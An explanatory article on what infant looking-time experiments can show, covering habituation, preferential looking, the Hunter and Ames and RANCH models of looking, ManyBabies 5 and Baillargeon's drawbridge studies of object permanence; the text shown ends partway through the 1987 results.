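# What looking-time experiments can and cannot show about infants' knowledge, and the same problem in testing AI

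## Why psychologists time how long infants look

Psychologists use looking-time experiments to study infants who are too young to speak or follow instructions. A researcher shows a baby pictures or short events and times how long the baby looks at each. Researchers treat a reliable difference between those times as evidence of what the baby can see and remember or, more ambitiously, of what the baby understands about the world. According to *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007), looking-time methods are the most common behavioural technique in research on infant perception, thinking and language. AI researchers have since borrowed them to test video models.

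Timing how long infants look gave psychologists a way to test what infants perceive. Philosophers such as Locke and Berkeley had held that a newborn has only meaningless sensations and learns to see objects by connecting those sensations with touch and action. William James agreed in 1890, calling the newborn's world a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Kellman and Arterberry (2006) point out in *Infant Visual Perception* that this view lasted partly because nobody knew how to test it. They quote the psychologist Riesen, who wrote in 1947 that "a young baby is too helpless to respond differentially to visual excitation". Aslin recalls that standard ophthalmology textbooks still claimed in the early 1960s that newborns were blind.

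### Piaget's search tests

Infants can't speak, so the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched what they did. He set small tasks for his own children, many of which involved hiding a toy, and recorded whether they searched for it. He was studying object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight, and he took active search as evidence that a child had a mature form of it.

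Johnson (2020), in *Object Concept*, sets out the sequence that Piaget described. In the first months, a baby may keep looking towards the door through which someone has left, which Piaget considered more passive than active. After about 4 months, babies look down for something they have dropped and will pull out a toy that sticks out from under a cover, but they typically do nothing if the cover hides the toy completely. At about 8 months they start searching for fully hidden toys, but a baby who has found the toy at place A and then watches an experimenter hide it at place B will often search at A again. According to the encyclopedia entry *Object Concept, Development of*, infants search at the latest hiding place from about 12 months if they saw the toy go there, but can't find it without having seen this until they are between 18 and 24 months old.

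Piaget read these failures as gaps in the child's concept of an object. When his 15-month-old daughter saw him in the garden and someone asked where papa was, she pointed to his office window. He took this as a sign that she did not yet understand that a person or thing is still the same one after it moves.

Many experiments have confirmed that infants under 8 months do not search for a hidden object, according to Macmillan's textbook material *Piaget's Concept of Object Permanence*, and Johnson counts hundreds of replications of the error with places A and B. But searching takes more than knowing that the toy is there. The baby has to form a plan, move the cover and grasp the toy, and infants only start learning to reach at 4 to 6 months. A baby who knows where the toy is but cannot organise the movements would behave just like one who doesn't know. The psychologist Renée Baillargeon has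 objected to the A and B task on these grounds, and other researchers attribute its errors to weak memory or trouble suppressing a habitual reach. In the usual terms, Piaget measured performance (what infants do under particular test conditions) and drew conclusions about competence (what they are able to do).

Infants control their eyes well before their hands, so looking was an obvious basis for a fairer test. Johnson (2026), in *Infant Perception*, says that later looking studies could challenge Piaget's timeline because looking needs no manual skill.

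### Fantz's discovery

The technique came from research on the simpler question of what infants can see. The American psychologist Robert Fantz read an early paper on it at a meeting in Chicago in May 1957 and published it the next year as *Pattern vision in young infants* (Fantz, 1958). He put two things in front of a baby and recorded which one the baby looked at, how often, and how long each look lasted. Babies looked more at patterned surfaces than at plain ones, as the vision scientist Russell Hamer recounts in American Scientist (2016).

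This method, called preferential looking, compares how long infants look at each of two displays. Saayman's 1963 master's thesis, *Responses of human infants to novel stimuli*, states the reasoning. If an infant looks consistently longer at one of two patterns, the infant can be said to "prefer" it, and must therefore be able to tell the two apart. "Prefer" is a technical term here and does not imply that the infant likes the pattern. Saayman also credits Staples with using the method in 1932 to test whether infants could tell colours apart, so Fantz was not the first to use it, though he made it systematic.

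The limitation of the method is that it works only where babies already favour one display. Fantz's experiment of 1964 pointed to a way round this. He again showed two pictures side by side, but over a series of trials one picture stayed the same while the other was new each time. The infants gradually moved their looking away from the unchanging picture and towards the new one. To do that, they had to carry some record of the old picture from one trial to the next, so the result was evidence of memory as well as of discrimination. (It did not show whether the babies were seeking out the new picture or avoiding the old one.)

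Habituation is the decline in looking as a display is repeated, and dishabituation is the recovery in looking when the display changes. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* (Mather, 2013) describes habituation as a mechanism that researchers have studied across the animal kingdom, and cites evidence for it in human newborns. The recovery helps rule out tiredness as the reason for the decline, because a tired baby would keep looking less even at something new. A set of photographs in a Macmillan textbook shows both responses in a 3-month-old. The baby stares wide-eyed at a picture of a face, yawns after three more showings, and by the sixth is more interested in her own dress. When a new face appears, she is visibly interested again.

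### One session from start to finish

Looking time is how long an infant looks at a display before looking away for a set period, typically two seconds, though some laboratories use one. *Object exploration facilitates 4-month-olds' mental rotation performance* describes a typical setup, in which the baby sits on a caregiver's lap in the dark, 60 cm from a screen. The example below uses invented looking times but follows the timing rules in *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants*, where a trial ended once the baby had looked away for more than one second, or after 20 seconds at most.

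A photograph of face A appears. The baby looks at it for 10 seconds, glances at the caregiver's sleeve for half a second, and looks back for another 8. The glance is too short to end the trial. Then the baby looks at the sleeve again, this time for more than a second, which ends the trial. The baby's looking time is 18 seconds.

Face A comes up again, and the baby looks for 15 seconds, then for 12 on the third trial. The average over these first three trials is 15 seconds. The trials continue until the average over three trials in a row drops to half that, or 7.5 seconds. Aslin calls this 50% rule the industry standard, and says that researchers arrived at their various criteria largely by trial and error. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that the rule is meant to bring every baby to a similar state of habituation, so that looking on the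 next trials reflects what is on the screen and not how quickly that baby loses interest.

In the test, each baby sees face A again and a new face, B, and half the babies see B first. If the babies look at A for about 6 seconds on average and at B for about 11, they have dishabituated to the new face, and the researcher concludes that infants of this age can tell the two photographs apart.

### From seconds to knowledge

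That conclusion is modest. Many of the best-known claims about infants go much further, and they get there through a chain of inferences:

1. Seconds of looking. The baby's eyes pointed at the display for a measured time.
2. Attention. The baby was taking the display in while the eyes pointed at it.
3. Detection of a difference. The baby looked longer at one display than at another because something in the baby's visual system or memory told them apart.
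4. Expectation. The baby had predicted one outcome, and looked longer because something else happened.
5. Knowledge. The prediction came from a general understanding, for example that hidden objects go on existing.

Only the first item on the list is a measurement. Each step from one item to the next needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects the measured behaviour to the mental process it is supposed to reveal.

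Even inferring attention from looking time requires an assumption. The review *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* states it as the view that babies' gazes are not random but reflect cognitive processes. That seems right on average, but Aslin points out that any total of looking time mixes active processing with blank stares, and a stopwatch cannot separate the two.

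Detection has the firmest support, and the work of Davida Teller, a psychologist at the University of Washington, shows why. In 1974 she changed the adult's job in Fantz's procedure. An observer hid behind a grey screen with a patch of black and white stripes on one side, watched the baby through a peephole, and guessed from the baby's behaviour which side the stripes were on. Each guess had a 50% chance of being right by luck, so five correct guesses in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time. Observers were nearly always right when the stripes were broad. Their accuracy fell towards 50% as the stripes got finer, and Teller took the width at which they were right 75% of the time as the limit of the baby's sight. One 8-week-old had 20/300 vision, about 15 times worse than a normal adult's. The evidence is firm because the baby's behaviour changes with the stripe width, which the experimenter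 controls, and the observer's accuracy can be compared with known limits of 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect performance.

A habituation test has no such curve; it shows only whether babies look reliably longer at the new display. But it is still good evidence that they detect a difference. If infants look longer again when shown face B, and a comparison group shown face A again does not, the first group must have distinguished the two photographs somehow. Aslin says that such a result "forces the conclusion". It doesn't show which difference they detected. Face B might have darker hair, and a baby could respond to the hair without registering that this is another person.

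Longer looking at one display is evidence that babies can tell it from the other. It is harder to show that they expected something, because they might also look longer at a display that has more movement in it or looks less like the earlier ones. This is a persistent problem for violation-of-expectation experiments, which compare how long babies look at an event that fits a supposed expectation and at one that breaks it. Johnson concedes in a 2020 entry that one can never be sure why infants look longer at the violations. Knowledge is harder still to show, because a baby might predict that this toy will reappear from behind this screen without having any general idea about hidden objects. Researchers also disagree about what would count as knowledge.

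Aslin uses a thought experiment about adults to make the same point, that many different states of mind can produce the same looking time. Three people watch a politician give a victory speech. Her bodyguard scans the faces and hands around her. Her husband and a member of the opposing party both gaze steadily at her face, but the opponent is looking for something to use at the next election. An eye-tracker would distinguish the bodyguard from the other two, but it would record the same pattern for the husband and the opponent.

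### Why equal looking proves little

Suppose instead that the babies look equally long at A and B. They may still have seen a difference, just as an adult may look equally long at photographs of two friends without mistaking one for the other. Teller wrote that when the observer in her procedure does no better than chance, information about the stripes was "lost somewhere between the display and the observer", and she could only hope that the loss happened in the baby's visual system.

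Habituation reduces the problem by making one display dull, which gives the baby a reason to favour the other. But it also relies on memory, because a baby who could tell A from B side by side may have forgotten A by the time B appears. A null result might therefore reflect poor memory rather than poor discrimination. Mather reviews a good deal of evidence that infants sometimes look longer at the familiar display. If some babies in a group do this while others favour the new one, a null result can also occur because the two preferences cancel out in the group average.

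A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one. This matters most for claims about age. The claim that infants can do something at 5 months but not at 3 depends partly on a failure to find a difference in the younger group, who probably also have weaker memories. Piaget's critics had made much the same complaint about his search tests, in which he took an infant's failure to lift a cloth as a sign that the infant lacked a concept. Looking-time experiments don't require infants to reach, but a failure still has several possible causes.

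### Rich and lean interpretations

Psychologists often explain the same looking times differently. A rich interpretation explains an infant's behaviour by concepts and reasoning. For example, a baby might look longer at an event because it conflicts with what the baby understands about objects. A lean interpretation uses only simpler processes, such as perception, memory and attention. The baby might instead look longer because the display is less familiar or has more going on in it.

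Neither reading is right by default. Aslin recommends that researchers describe their findings in terms of the simplest mechanism that would produce them, and he is wary of using words like "surprise" and "reasoning" to label looking times. But he also thinks that a large set of experiments, each varying the displays slightly, can converge on a sensible interpretation, and defenders of rich readings appeal to this convergence. Johnson's 2020 entry mentions dozens of related findings that researchers have taken as evidence that young infants perceive objects as persisting out of sight. The field's history gives some reason to be cautious about assuming too little as well as too much, since the people who assumed the least about newborns mistakenly called them blind.

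Whether a rich or lean account is right is a separate question from whether an ability is innate, though people often confuse the two. In 1961, *The Origin of Form Perception* in Scientific American reported that experiments indicated the ability to perceive form is innate, with maturation and learning also playing important roles. This claim is about where perception comes from, and a lean account also accepts that infants perceive form. A rich account could also be right without innateness, since an infant could acquire a real concept of objects by watching them for a few months.

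The two camps mostly agree about detection but disagree about expectation and knowledge. Another finding that infants look longer at some event does little to settle the dispute, because both camps already predict it. An experiment helps when it changes the display so that a baby who understands the event and a baby who merely finds it unfamiliar should look for different lengths of time.

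## What makes an infant look longer or look away

Throughout a looking-time experiment, the baby repeatedly chooses whether to keep looking at the screen or look at something else. The meaning of a long look depends on what drives that choice. Psychologists have several accounts of this and don't yet agree, but some of the accounts make predictions that experiments can test.

### How a trial ends

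In an infant-controlled trial, the display stays on until the baby looks away for a set time. Experimenters choose that time, and their choice affects how much looking they record. Suppose a baby looks at a face for 8 seconds, away for 1.5, back for 6, and then away for good. A laboratory with a one-second rule records 8 seconds of looking, and a laboratory with a two-second rule records 14.

Some experiments use more than one threshold for looking away. Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts*, tested infants over video calls. The experimenter ended a trial once the baby had looked away for more than three seconds, but the recorded looking time included only the time before the first look away of two seconds. A baby who never looked away got a looking time of 60 seconds.

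The habituation criterion then determines how many trials the baby sees. In the invented session of the previous section, the baby had to get down to an average of 7.5 seconds over three trials, half of the starting average. The whole session might go like this:

| Trial | Looking time (seconds) | Average of the last three trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | |
| 2 | 15 | |
| 3 | 12 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 12.7 |
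| 5 | 9 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 6 | 7.3 |

The baby meets the criterion on trial 7. The look on trial 6 was shorter than 7.5 seconds, but a single short look could be an accident, so it isn't enough. Averaging only partly solves this. If a noise in the corridor had cut the fifth look to 2 seconds, the average would have dropped to 6.7 by trial 6, and the baby would have gone on to the test while still fairly interested in face A. The next look might then be longer whatever was on the screen, which is one reason to show face A again as a comparison.

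Many experiments have no criterion and instead use familiarization, in which researchers show the display for a preset time. This is quicker, but babies learn at different speeds, so they reach the test having learned different amounts. How much that matters depends on how a baby's looking changes as it learns.

### Hunter and Ames's account

Hunter and Ames's 1988 model is the most influential account of infants' looking preferences, according to *ManyBabies 5* (Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues, 2023). In this model, infants look at what they are still learning about. Suppose a baby sees picture A for a while and then has a choice between A and a new picture, B. If the baby has hardly begun to learn A, it shows no preference. If it has partly learned A, it looks longer at A because it still has more to learn from it. This is a familiarity preference. Once the baby has finished learning A,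 it looks longer at B because it has more to learn from B, which is a novelty preference.

Hunter and Ames named three things that affect how fast a baby shifts from preferring a familiar picture to preferring a new one. Longer exposure moves the baby towards preferring the new one. Older infants shift sooner, and all infants take longer if the task is difficult, for example because the picture is complicated. So after ten seconds with the same picture, a 4-month-old might still prefer it while a 10-month-old prefers a new one. If the picture were more complicated, the 10-month-old might still prefer the familiar one too.

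The trouble is that Hunter and Ames gave no way of measuring how much information a picture contains or how much of it a baby has learned. If babies look longer at the new picture, a researcher can say that they had finished learning the old one. If they look longer at the old picture, they had only partly learned it. Even a null result fits, because the babies might not have started learning, or might have been passing from one preference to the other. (*Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words* mentions a dispute over whether the passage includes a period of no preference at all, and suggests that any such period is very brief.)

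Raz and colleagues give an example of how infants' preferences can be explained after the results are in. In 2009 Johnson and colleagues published experiments on whether infants of 8 and 11 months can learn rules. The 8-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, the 11-month-olds preferred the familiar in three others, and four further conditions showed no significant difference. Hunter and Ames's model predicts the opposite based on age alone, since older infants should move on to novelty sooner. Johnson and colleagues afterwards attributed the pattern to some combination of harder rules and faster learning in the older group. That may be right, but they could have explained a different pattern just as easily.

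Babies sometimes prefer one kind of display and sometimes the other. This does little harm when a researcher only wants to know whether they can tell two displays apart, since a reliable preference for either is evidence that they can. It is a serious problem for violation-of-expectation experiments, because the argument depends on babies looking longer at one particular event.

The model can be tested by varying exposure and keeping everything else the same. With more exposure, babies should go from preferring the familiar to preferring the new. Kosie and colleagues report that several studies have found this shift, while others have found limited evidence for it. Raz and colleagues add that the studies that measured familiarity preferences systematically tend to be old and small, with little or no data available to check.

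Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also raise a problem for Hunter and Ames. In studies of how infants pick words out of their native language, infants preferred familiar words throughout the first year. In studies where they learned made-up words from the statistics of a stream of syllables, they preferred novelty from 4 to 11 months. Neither set of studies shows the switch with age that one would expect from Hunter and Ames, though a defender could say that the first task stays hard all year and the second is easy from the start.

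### Moderately surprising events

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, avoided part of this problem by computing a probability for each event that a baby saw. They showed 7- and 8-month-olds a stream of events in which objects appeared in particular places. The probabilities came from an ideal learner, a program that computes the best conclusions that the events so far support and uses them to calculate how likely each new one is.

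The number was the event's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose a toy has popped out of the left-hand box six times, the middle box once and the right-hand box never. A simple learner might start by counting one imaginary appearance for each box, so that no box has a probability of zero. It would then give the left-hand box a probability of 7/10, the middle box 2/10 and the right-hand box 1/10. The surprisal is 0.5 bits for a toy on the left, 2.3 bits for one in the middle and 3.3 bits for one on the right.

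Kidd and colleagues found that babies were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal (a measure of how unexpected an event is), and least likely to look away from those in between. The curve was U-shaped, so the babies were not simply looking longer at whatever was least expected. The proposed explanation is that babies have nothing left to learn from highly predictable events and may be unable to learn from highly unpredictable ones. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar findings for older children, and for adults choosing between images.

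The result resembles Hunter and Ames's account, in which partly learned displays are the most attractive, and some researchers have suggested that the two are the same phenomenon. But Kidd and colleagues' experiments used a rapid stream of separate events, and their model relates one number per event to the chance that the infant looks away. The model doesn't explain why a baby would look at one unchanging face for 18 seconds, since an ideal learner would take in the whole picture at once and have no reason to keep looking.

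### RANCH

RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation) is a model designed to explain what makes an infant look longer or look away. Anjie Cao, Gal Raz, Rebecca Saxe and Michael Frank proposed it in 2022 and tested it on adults. The group extended it to infants in *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* (2025). In the model, looking is a way of collecting information through an unreliable sense. One glance gives only a rough impression, so the baby keeps looking until another glance would add so little that it would be better to look elsewhere. "Rational" means that the model's behaviour is a good way of gathering information under those limits. It doesn't imply that babies do calculations.

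The model works in three stages. It first turns each picture into numbers with ResNet-50, a standard neural network trained to classify photographs. The network gives similar numbers to similar pictures. The researchers reduced these numbers to three dimensions, so that each picture became a point in a three-dimensional space. They used only three because each further dimension would have multiplied the computing time. The three dimensions captured 57.9% of the variation between their pictures.

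In the second stage, the model receives only noisy samples of the picture, each of which is the true point plus some random error. It uses them to estimate a concept, which is a cloud of points with an average position μ and a spread σ. The model starts with a prior distribution over μ and σ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every sample. If the samples keep coming from the same animal, the estimate gradually settles.

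The third stage is the choice between taking another sample and looking away. This depends on the expected information gain, or EIG:

EIG = E[KL(P(μ,σ | zₜ₊₁), P(μ,σ | zₜ))]

The terms, from the inside out, are:

- zₜ is the evidence from the samples so far, and zₜ₊₁ is the evidence after one more sample, which the learner has yet to take.
- P(μ,σ | zₜ) is what the learner believes now about the position and spread of the concept.
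- P(μ,σ | zₜ₊₁) is what the learner would believe after that next sample.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of beliefs is from the first. It is zero if the new sample would change nothing.
- E is an average over all the samples that might come next, with the likelier ones counting for more. The learner needs it because it has to decide before it knows what the next sample will be.

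Suppose a learner thinks that a blurry animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and that each glance gives the right answer 80% of the time. A first glance that suggests a cat would make the learner 80% sure of a cat, and the divergence between the old and new beliefs would be 0.28 bits. A glance that suggests a dog would shift the beliefs equally far the other way, so the expected gain from the first glance is also 0.28 bits. If the first glance suggests a cat, the expected gain from a second is 0.18 bits. If the second also suggests a cat, the learner is 94% sure, and the expected gain from a third is only 0.07 bits.

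RANCH compares the EIG with a constant, EIG_env, which stands for the information available elsewhere in the room. If that were 0.1 bits, the third glance would be worth less than looking away. The model could still take it, because it keeps looking with a probability of exp(EIG) / (exp(EIG) + exp(EIG_env)). A higher EIG makes another sample more likely but not certain. In the model's version of dishabituation, a new animal appears and its samples land away from the cloud that the model has learned. The model's beliefs shift, the EIG of further samples rises, and the model takes more of them. To compare the model with a baby, the researchers assume that looking time increases linearly with the number of samples.

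### Testing RANCH on infants and adults

In the main experiment, 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months took part over Zoom. Each infant watched six blocks. In each block, curtains on the screen opened on an animated animal, which moved on the spot for three seconds before the curtains closed. This happened between zero and nine times, depending on the block. Each block ended with a single infant-controlled test trial showing either the same animal or a new one.

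Most experiments give each baby one amount of exposure, so any comparison between amounts is also a comparison between different babies. In this experiment, every baby had three amounts of exposure, each given twice, once with the familiar animal at the end and once with a new one. This is an improvement because looking times vary a lot between babies and even between sessions with the same baby.

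Infants looked less at the familiar animal the more often they had seen it. After eight or nine showings, they looked clearly longer at a new animal than at the old one. The researchers found no familiarity preference after any amount of exposure, even the shortest. They also tested for the curved relation between exposure and looking expected from Hunter and Ames's account and from the U-shaped finding, but found no evidence of it.

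A further 470 adults did a similar experiment online, pressing a key when they wanted to move on. They habituated and dishabituated too, and again showed no familiarity preference. Raz and colleagues had found the same in 64 children aged 3 to 5, who pressed the space bar to meet a series of "monster friends". After just one showing of a monster, the children already looked longer at a new one. (Raz and colleagues also reported on 66 infants, but their two groups match the first two groups of the later experiment in size and design, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate evidence.)

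RANCH reproduced the main pattern in infants and adults. The researchers then changed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. It fitted badly without noise in the samples, and also when random sampling replaced the information-based choice. They also tried two other quantities in place of EIG. KL divergence, which measures the information gained from the sample just taken rather than the expected gain, did about as well as EIG. Surprisal did worse for both infants and adults, mainly because the model's looking times for familiar animals no longer matched theirs.

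Surprisal can be high even when there is nothing to learn. Any particular pattern of dots on an untuned television is extremely improbable, but a viewer learns nothing from it. Something similar may have happened in the model. If the samples are noisy, each one is still a little unexpected even after the model has learned the animal well, so a learner that follows surprisal has a reason to keep looking at it.

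RANCH matched the infants better when fitted with a lot of perceptual noise, and the adults better when fitted with little. This agrees with earlier evidence that infants' vision is noisier.

A second experiment tested whether RANCH could predict how much infants dishabituate, or look longer again when something changes. After eight or nine showings of an animal, 123 infants saw either the same animal again or one of four changes: the animal facing the other way, a different animal, two copies of the animal, or a fruit or vegetable. The researchers kept the model settings that had worked best in the first experiment. RANCH's predictions accounted for 66% of the variation in the infants' looking times and 72% of the variation among 468 adults who did a similar task.

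That is a good fit, but the order of the four changes differed between groups. Infants looked longest at the fruit and the pair of animals, with almost equal effects. The effect of a different animal was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance, and turning the animal round had no detectable effect. In RANCH, the different animal ranked above the pair, while for adults the pair ranked last. The effect of a different animal appeared in the sample tested over Zoom but not in a second sample tested through a website, where the researchers had meant to use it to check data quality.

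### What the reviewers objected to

The two reviewers for the journal eLife raised several objections, which it published with the authors' replies.

One reviewer of the RANCH paper thought its claims were too broad. The infants saw the same picture repeatedly, which left little to learn, whereas infants in language studies have to extract a pattern from a stream of sounds. Infants may be more likely to prefer the familiar when there is more to learn. The researchers agreed to limit their claims to visual habituation and added "visual" to the title. Other models show that the learning problem can change what it is rational to look at. Dubey and Griffiths found that a learner should prefer novelty if past and future events are unrelated, but can do better by studying familiar things if those are likely to come up again. A 2022 model by Karni and colleagues takes into account how often the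 learner will need a piece of information, and predicts both familiarity and novelty preferences. RANCH's failure to predict familiarity preferences therefore comes from the particular problem its designers gave it, rather than from rational learning in general.

The other reviewer complained that the researchers had not tested RANCH against a rival model. They replied that there was no suitable rival. They had tried for a considerable time to adapt Kidd and colleagues' account, but too much of it was unspecified, including the exact shape of the U. In their derivation, the account predicts a novelty preference if a new animal starts below the most attractive level of surprisal, a familiarity preference if it starts above that level, and no preference if it starts exactly there. When applied to habituation rather than streams of events, the account is therefore about as flexible as Hunter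 and Ames's. The reviewer still has a point, because outperforming altered versions of itself is weaker support for RANCH than outperforming an independent model would be, such as the dynamic field model, which simulates habituation with patterns of neural activity.

The same reviewer asked whether the experiments could distinguish EIG from KL divergence. They couldn't, and the authors left this to future work. So the data support the idea that babies' looking depends on how much they are learning, but not the more specific idea that it depends on how much they expect to learn next.

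The reviewer also asked what would falsify the model, given that it got the order of the changes wrong. The authors answered that RANCH compares pictures only by how they look, while infants may also respond to number itself. They have some evidence for this. Infants who had not first watched a single animal looked no longer at pairs than at single animals, so the pairs were not just more interesting. But if a good fit supports the model and a bad fit is taken as a sign of some further ability in the infant, it is hard to see what result would count against the model. The authors said it would take larger discrepancies that persist across several studies.

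Another worry was that the model had many parts, so a mismatch with the data might come from ResNet-50 rather than from the theory of looking. The researchers replied that they had not fitted the network to their data and that other networks placed the pictures at similar distances from one another. However, they had to shrink the distances before the model behaved sensibly. With the original distances in the first experiment, the model took more samples from the familiar animal than from the new one. They blame this on the approximation used in their calculations, which is plausible. They also had to shrink the distances more for the second experiment than for the first, which somewhat weakens the claim that the model carried over to new pictures without adjustment.

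The reviewer also wondered whether the experiment found no familiarity preference because individual babies' interest peaked at different points, so that the peaks vanished in the group average. The design can't settle this, because each baby contributed only one look at the familiar animal and one at a new animal for each amount of exposure. The authors accept that familiarity preferences may exist but be too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

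### ManyBabies 5

A much larger, direct test of Hunter and Ames's model is under way. It is the fifth project of ManyBabies, a network of researchers on six continents who run the same infant experiment in many laboratories at once. Before collecting any data, Kosie and colleagues set out a plan to test at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old in about 40 laboratories.

Each infant sees 12 trials. A single picture appears until the infant has looked at it for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds. Laboratories without the equipment or staff to track looking live can show the picture for a fixed time instead. The same picture then appears next to a new one for two 5-second periods, with the sides swapped in between. The measure is the share of looking time in these two periods that the infant spends on the new picture.

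The pictures are of two kinds that infants are unlikely to have seen before. "Fribbles" are colourful computer-generated figures with one appendage in the simple version and four in the complicated one. Fractals repeat the same shape at smaller and smaller scales, three times in the simple version and six in the complicated one. The new picture is always as complicated as the old one, so a baby can't prefer it for being simpler or more complicated.

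The three main hypotheses are that the preference for novelty will be stronger after longer exposure, in older infants, and for simpler pictures. For each hypothesis, the sample gives at least a 96% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the researchers find no significant effect, they will also test whether they can rule out an effect of that size, which makes a null result far more informative than usual.

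RANCH, like Hunter and Ames, predicts that the preference for novelty grows with exposure, so confirming the first hypothesis would not by itself favour either. They disagree about whether infants ever prefer the old picture. If infants spend more than half of the test looking at it after a short exposure, RANCH in its present form is wrong about them. This is most likely to happen with the youngest infants, complicated pictures and only 5 seconds of exposure. If even these infants prefer the new picture, defenders of Hunter and Ames could still say that 5 seconds was too long, but it would be harder to explain other experiments by a familiarity preference without independent evidence for one.

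No results from *ManyBabies 5* appear to be out as of early October 2026. In an earlier version of *ManyBabies 5*, data collection was to end in June 2024 and the paper was to be finished by the end of that year. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* page lists the project there as active from May 2025 to the end of August 2026. MB5-Meta, a companion meta-analysis of existing studies, also appears to be unfinished. Its undated *Project Overview* gives its status as reviewing the literature and coding articles.

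### Long looks and surprise

Researchers often say that a baby who looks longer at an event is surprised by it. These models give reasons to doubt that, if "surprised" means that the baby gave the event a low probability. Kidd and colleagues' infants were more likely to look away from the least probable events than from moderately improbable ones. In the RANCH experiments, surprisal was the worst of the three explanations for looking times. Neither result rules out a link between surprise and looking, and other modellers relate infants' looking to a form of surprise. But an improbable event may also be a good opportunity to learn, and a baby might look longer for that reason.

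It is also unclear what the baby would be learning about. RANCH has only a point in a space of pictures and an estimate of where the next one will fall, with no beliefs about solid objects or whether hidden things still exist. Yet its simulated looking time is longer for a new animal, and longer still for a carrot. When babies look longer at a toy that seems to pass through a wall, they may be learning that something is wrong with their idea of walls, or they may be taking in an unfamiliar arrangement of shapes.

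A model like this could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could use it to calculate how much longer infants should look at an event based only on how different it looks, then check whether they look longer than that. In a small example from the RANCH experiment, infants responded more strongly to pairs of animals than the difference between the pictures predicted. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the model's measure of visual difference, and ResNet-50 learned its measure from labelled photographs, which is not how a 7-month-old learns to see.

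## How a violation-of-expectation experiment works

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, introduced the violation-of-expectation method to test whether babies too young to search for a hidden object still know it is there. Other psychologists had already tried to test this using eye movements. T. G. R. Bower had reported that young infants look ahead to where a moving object should reappear from behind a screen, but a baby might do that just by continuing an eye movement that began while the object was in view.

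The new test was less direct. It relied on the fact that one solid object can't pass through another. If babies look longer when a screen appears to swing through a hidden box, this suggests that they took account of the box while they couldn't see it.

### The rotating screen

The 21 infants in the main experiment were 5 months and 12 days old on average. Each sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen that lay flat on the floor of a display box. The screen could swing 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swing back. Two observers watched the baby through peepholes and pressed a button whenever the baby looked at the display. The observers could not see the events and did not know their order, and the parent wore glasses that blocked the view.

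The session had three stages:

1. Habituation. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees with nothing behind it. Trials continued until looking had dropped by the usual 50%, which took about seven of them.
2. The box. The experimenters stood a yellow box behind the screen and gave the baby two short looks at it.
3. Test. Each baby saw two events in alternation, up to three times each. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped after 120 degrees when it reached the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, then swung back to reveal the box standing where it had been.

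The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror and two identical compartments. When the screen reached the box, they switched the lights so that the baby saw a reflection of the other compartment, where a second screen completed the movement with no box in the way. Adults who didn't know the trick noticed only a brief flicker. The habituation event included the same flicker, so it was familiar by the time of the test.

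The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. They did so on all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first.

### Novelty against violation

Ordinary habituation experiments rely on infants' response to novelty, but in the drawbridge experiment that response could have confounded the result. If the researchers had habituated infants to the 120-degree swing, the impossible event would have been new as well as impossible, and infants could have looked longer at it for either reason.

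They therefore made the impossible event resemble the habituation event. By the time of the test, the babies had repeatedly seen the 180-degree swing, but the shorter swing in the possible event was new. A baby who took no account of the hidden box should have looked longer at the possible event. Any preference for novelty would have worked against longer looking at the impossible event.

This arrangement doesn't deal with a baby who simply likes larger movements. It also makes things worse if the baby has a familiarity preference, since the familiar movement is the one in the impossible event. To check for a liking for the larger swing, Baillargeon and colleagues tested another 22 infants with the box to one side, where the screen could not hit it. The possible causes of looking lead to different predictions:

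| What drives looking | Box in the screen's path | Box out of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the movement | Longer at 120° | Longer at 120° |
| A liking for larger movements | Longer at 180° | Longer at 180° |
| Preference for the familiar movement | Longer at 180° | Longer at 180° |
| Expecting the screen to stop at the box | Longer at 180° | No difference, or longer at 120° |
| Observed result | Longer at 180° | No overall difference |

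Only the expectation fits both columns. The control result was less clear, though, because infants who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, while those who saw the 120-degree swing first showed no preference. The researchers also analysed the two experiments separately, and a reliable difference in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the groups differ. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, later attributed looking in this task to preferences for novelty and familiarity.

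### The 1987 follow-up

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger babies and improved the control. In the earlier control, the box stood to one side, so babies might have looked equally long at both events because they were staring at the box and ignoring the screen. The new control group saw the same two swings without a box.

She also replaced the mirror with a platform that lowered the box out of the way once the screen had hidden it. The experimenters moved the platform in every event, even when there was no box, so that infants could not tell the events apart by its sound. In the possible event, the screen now paused for two seconds when it reached the box, so that the box stayed hidden for a similar share of the time in both events.

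The average looking times per trial, in seconds, were:

| Infants | 180° swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box (12 infants) | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box (12) | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, fast habituators (9) | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, slow habituators (11) | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy in place of box, fast habituators (12) | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy in place of box, slow habituators (12) | 23.2 | 26.4 |

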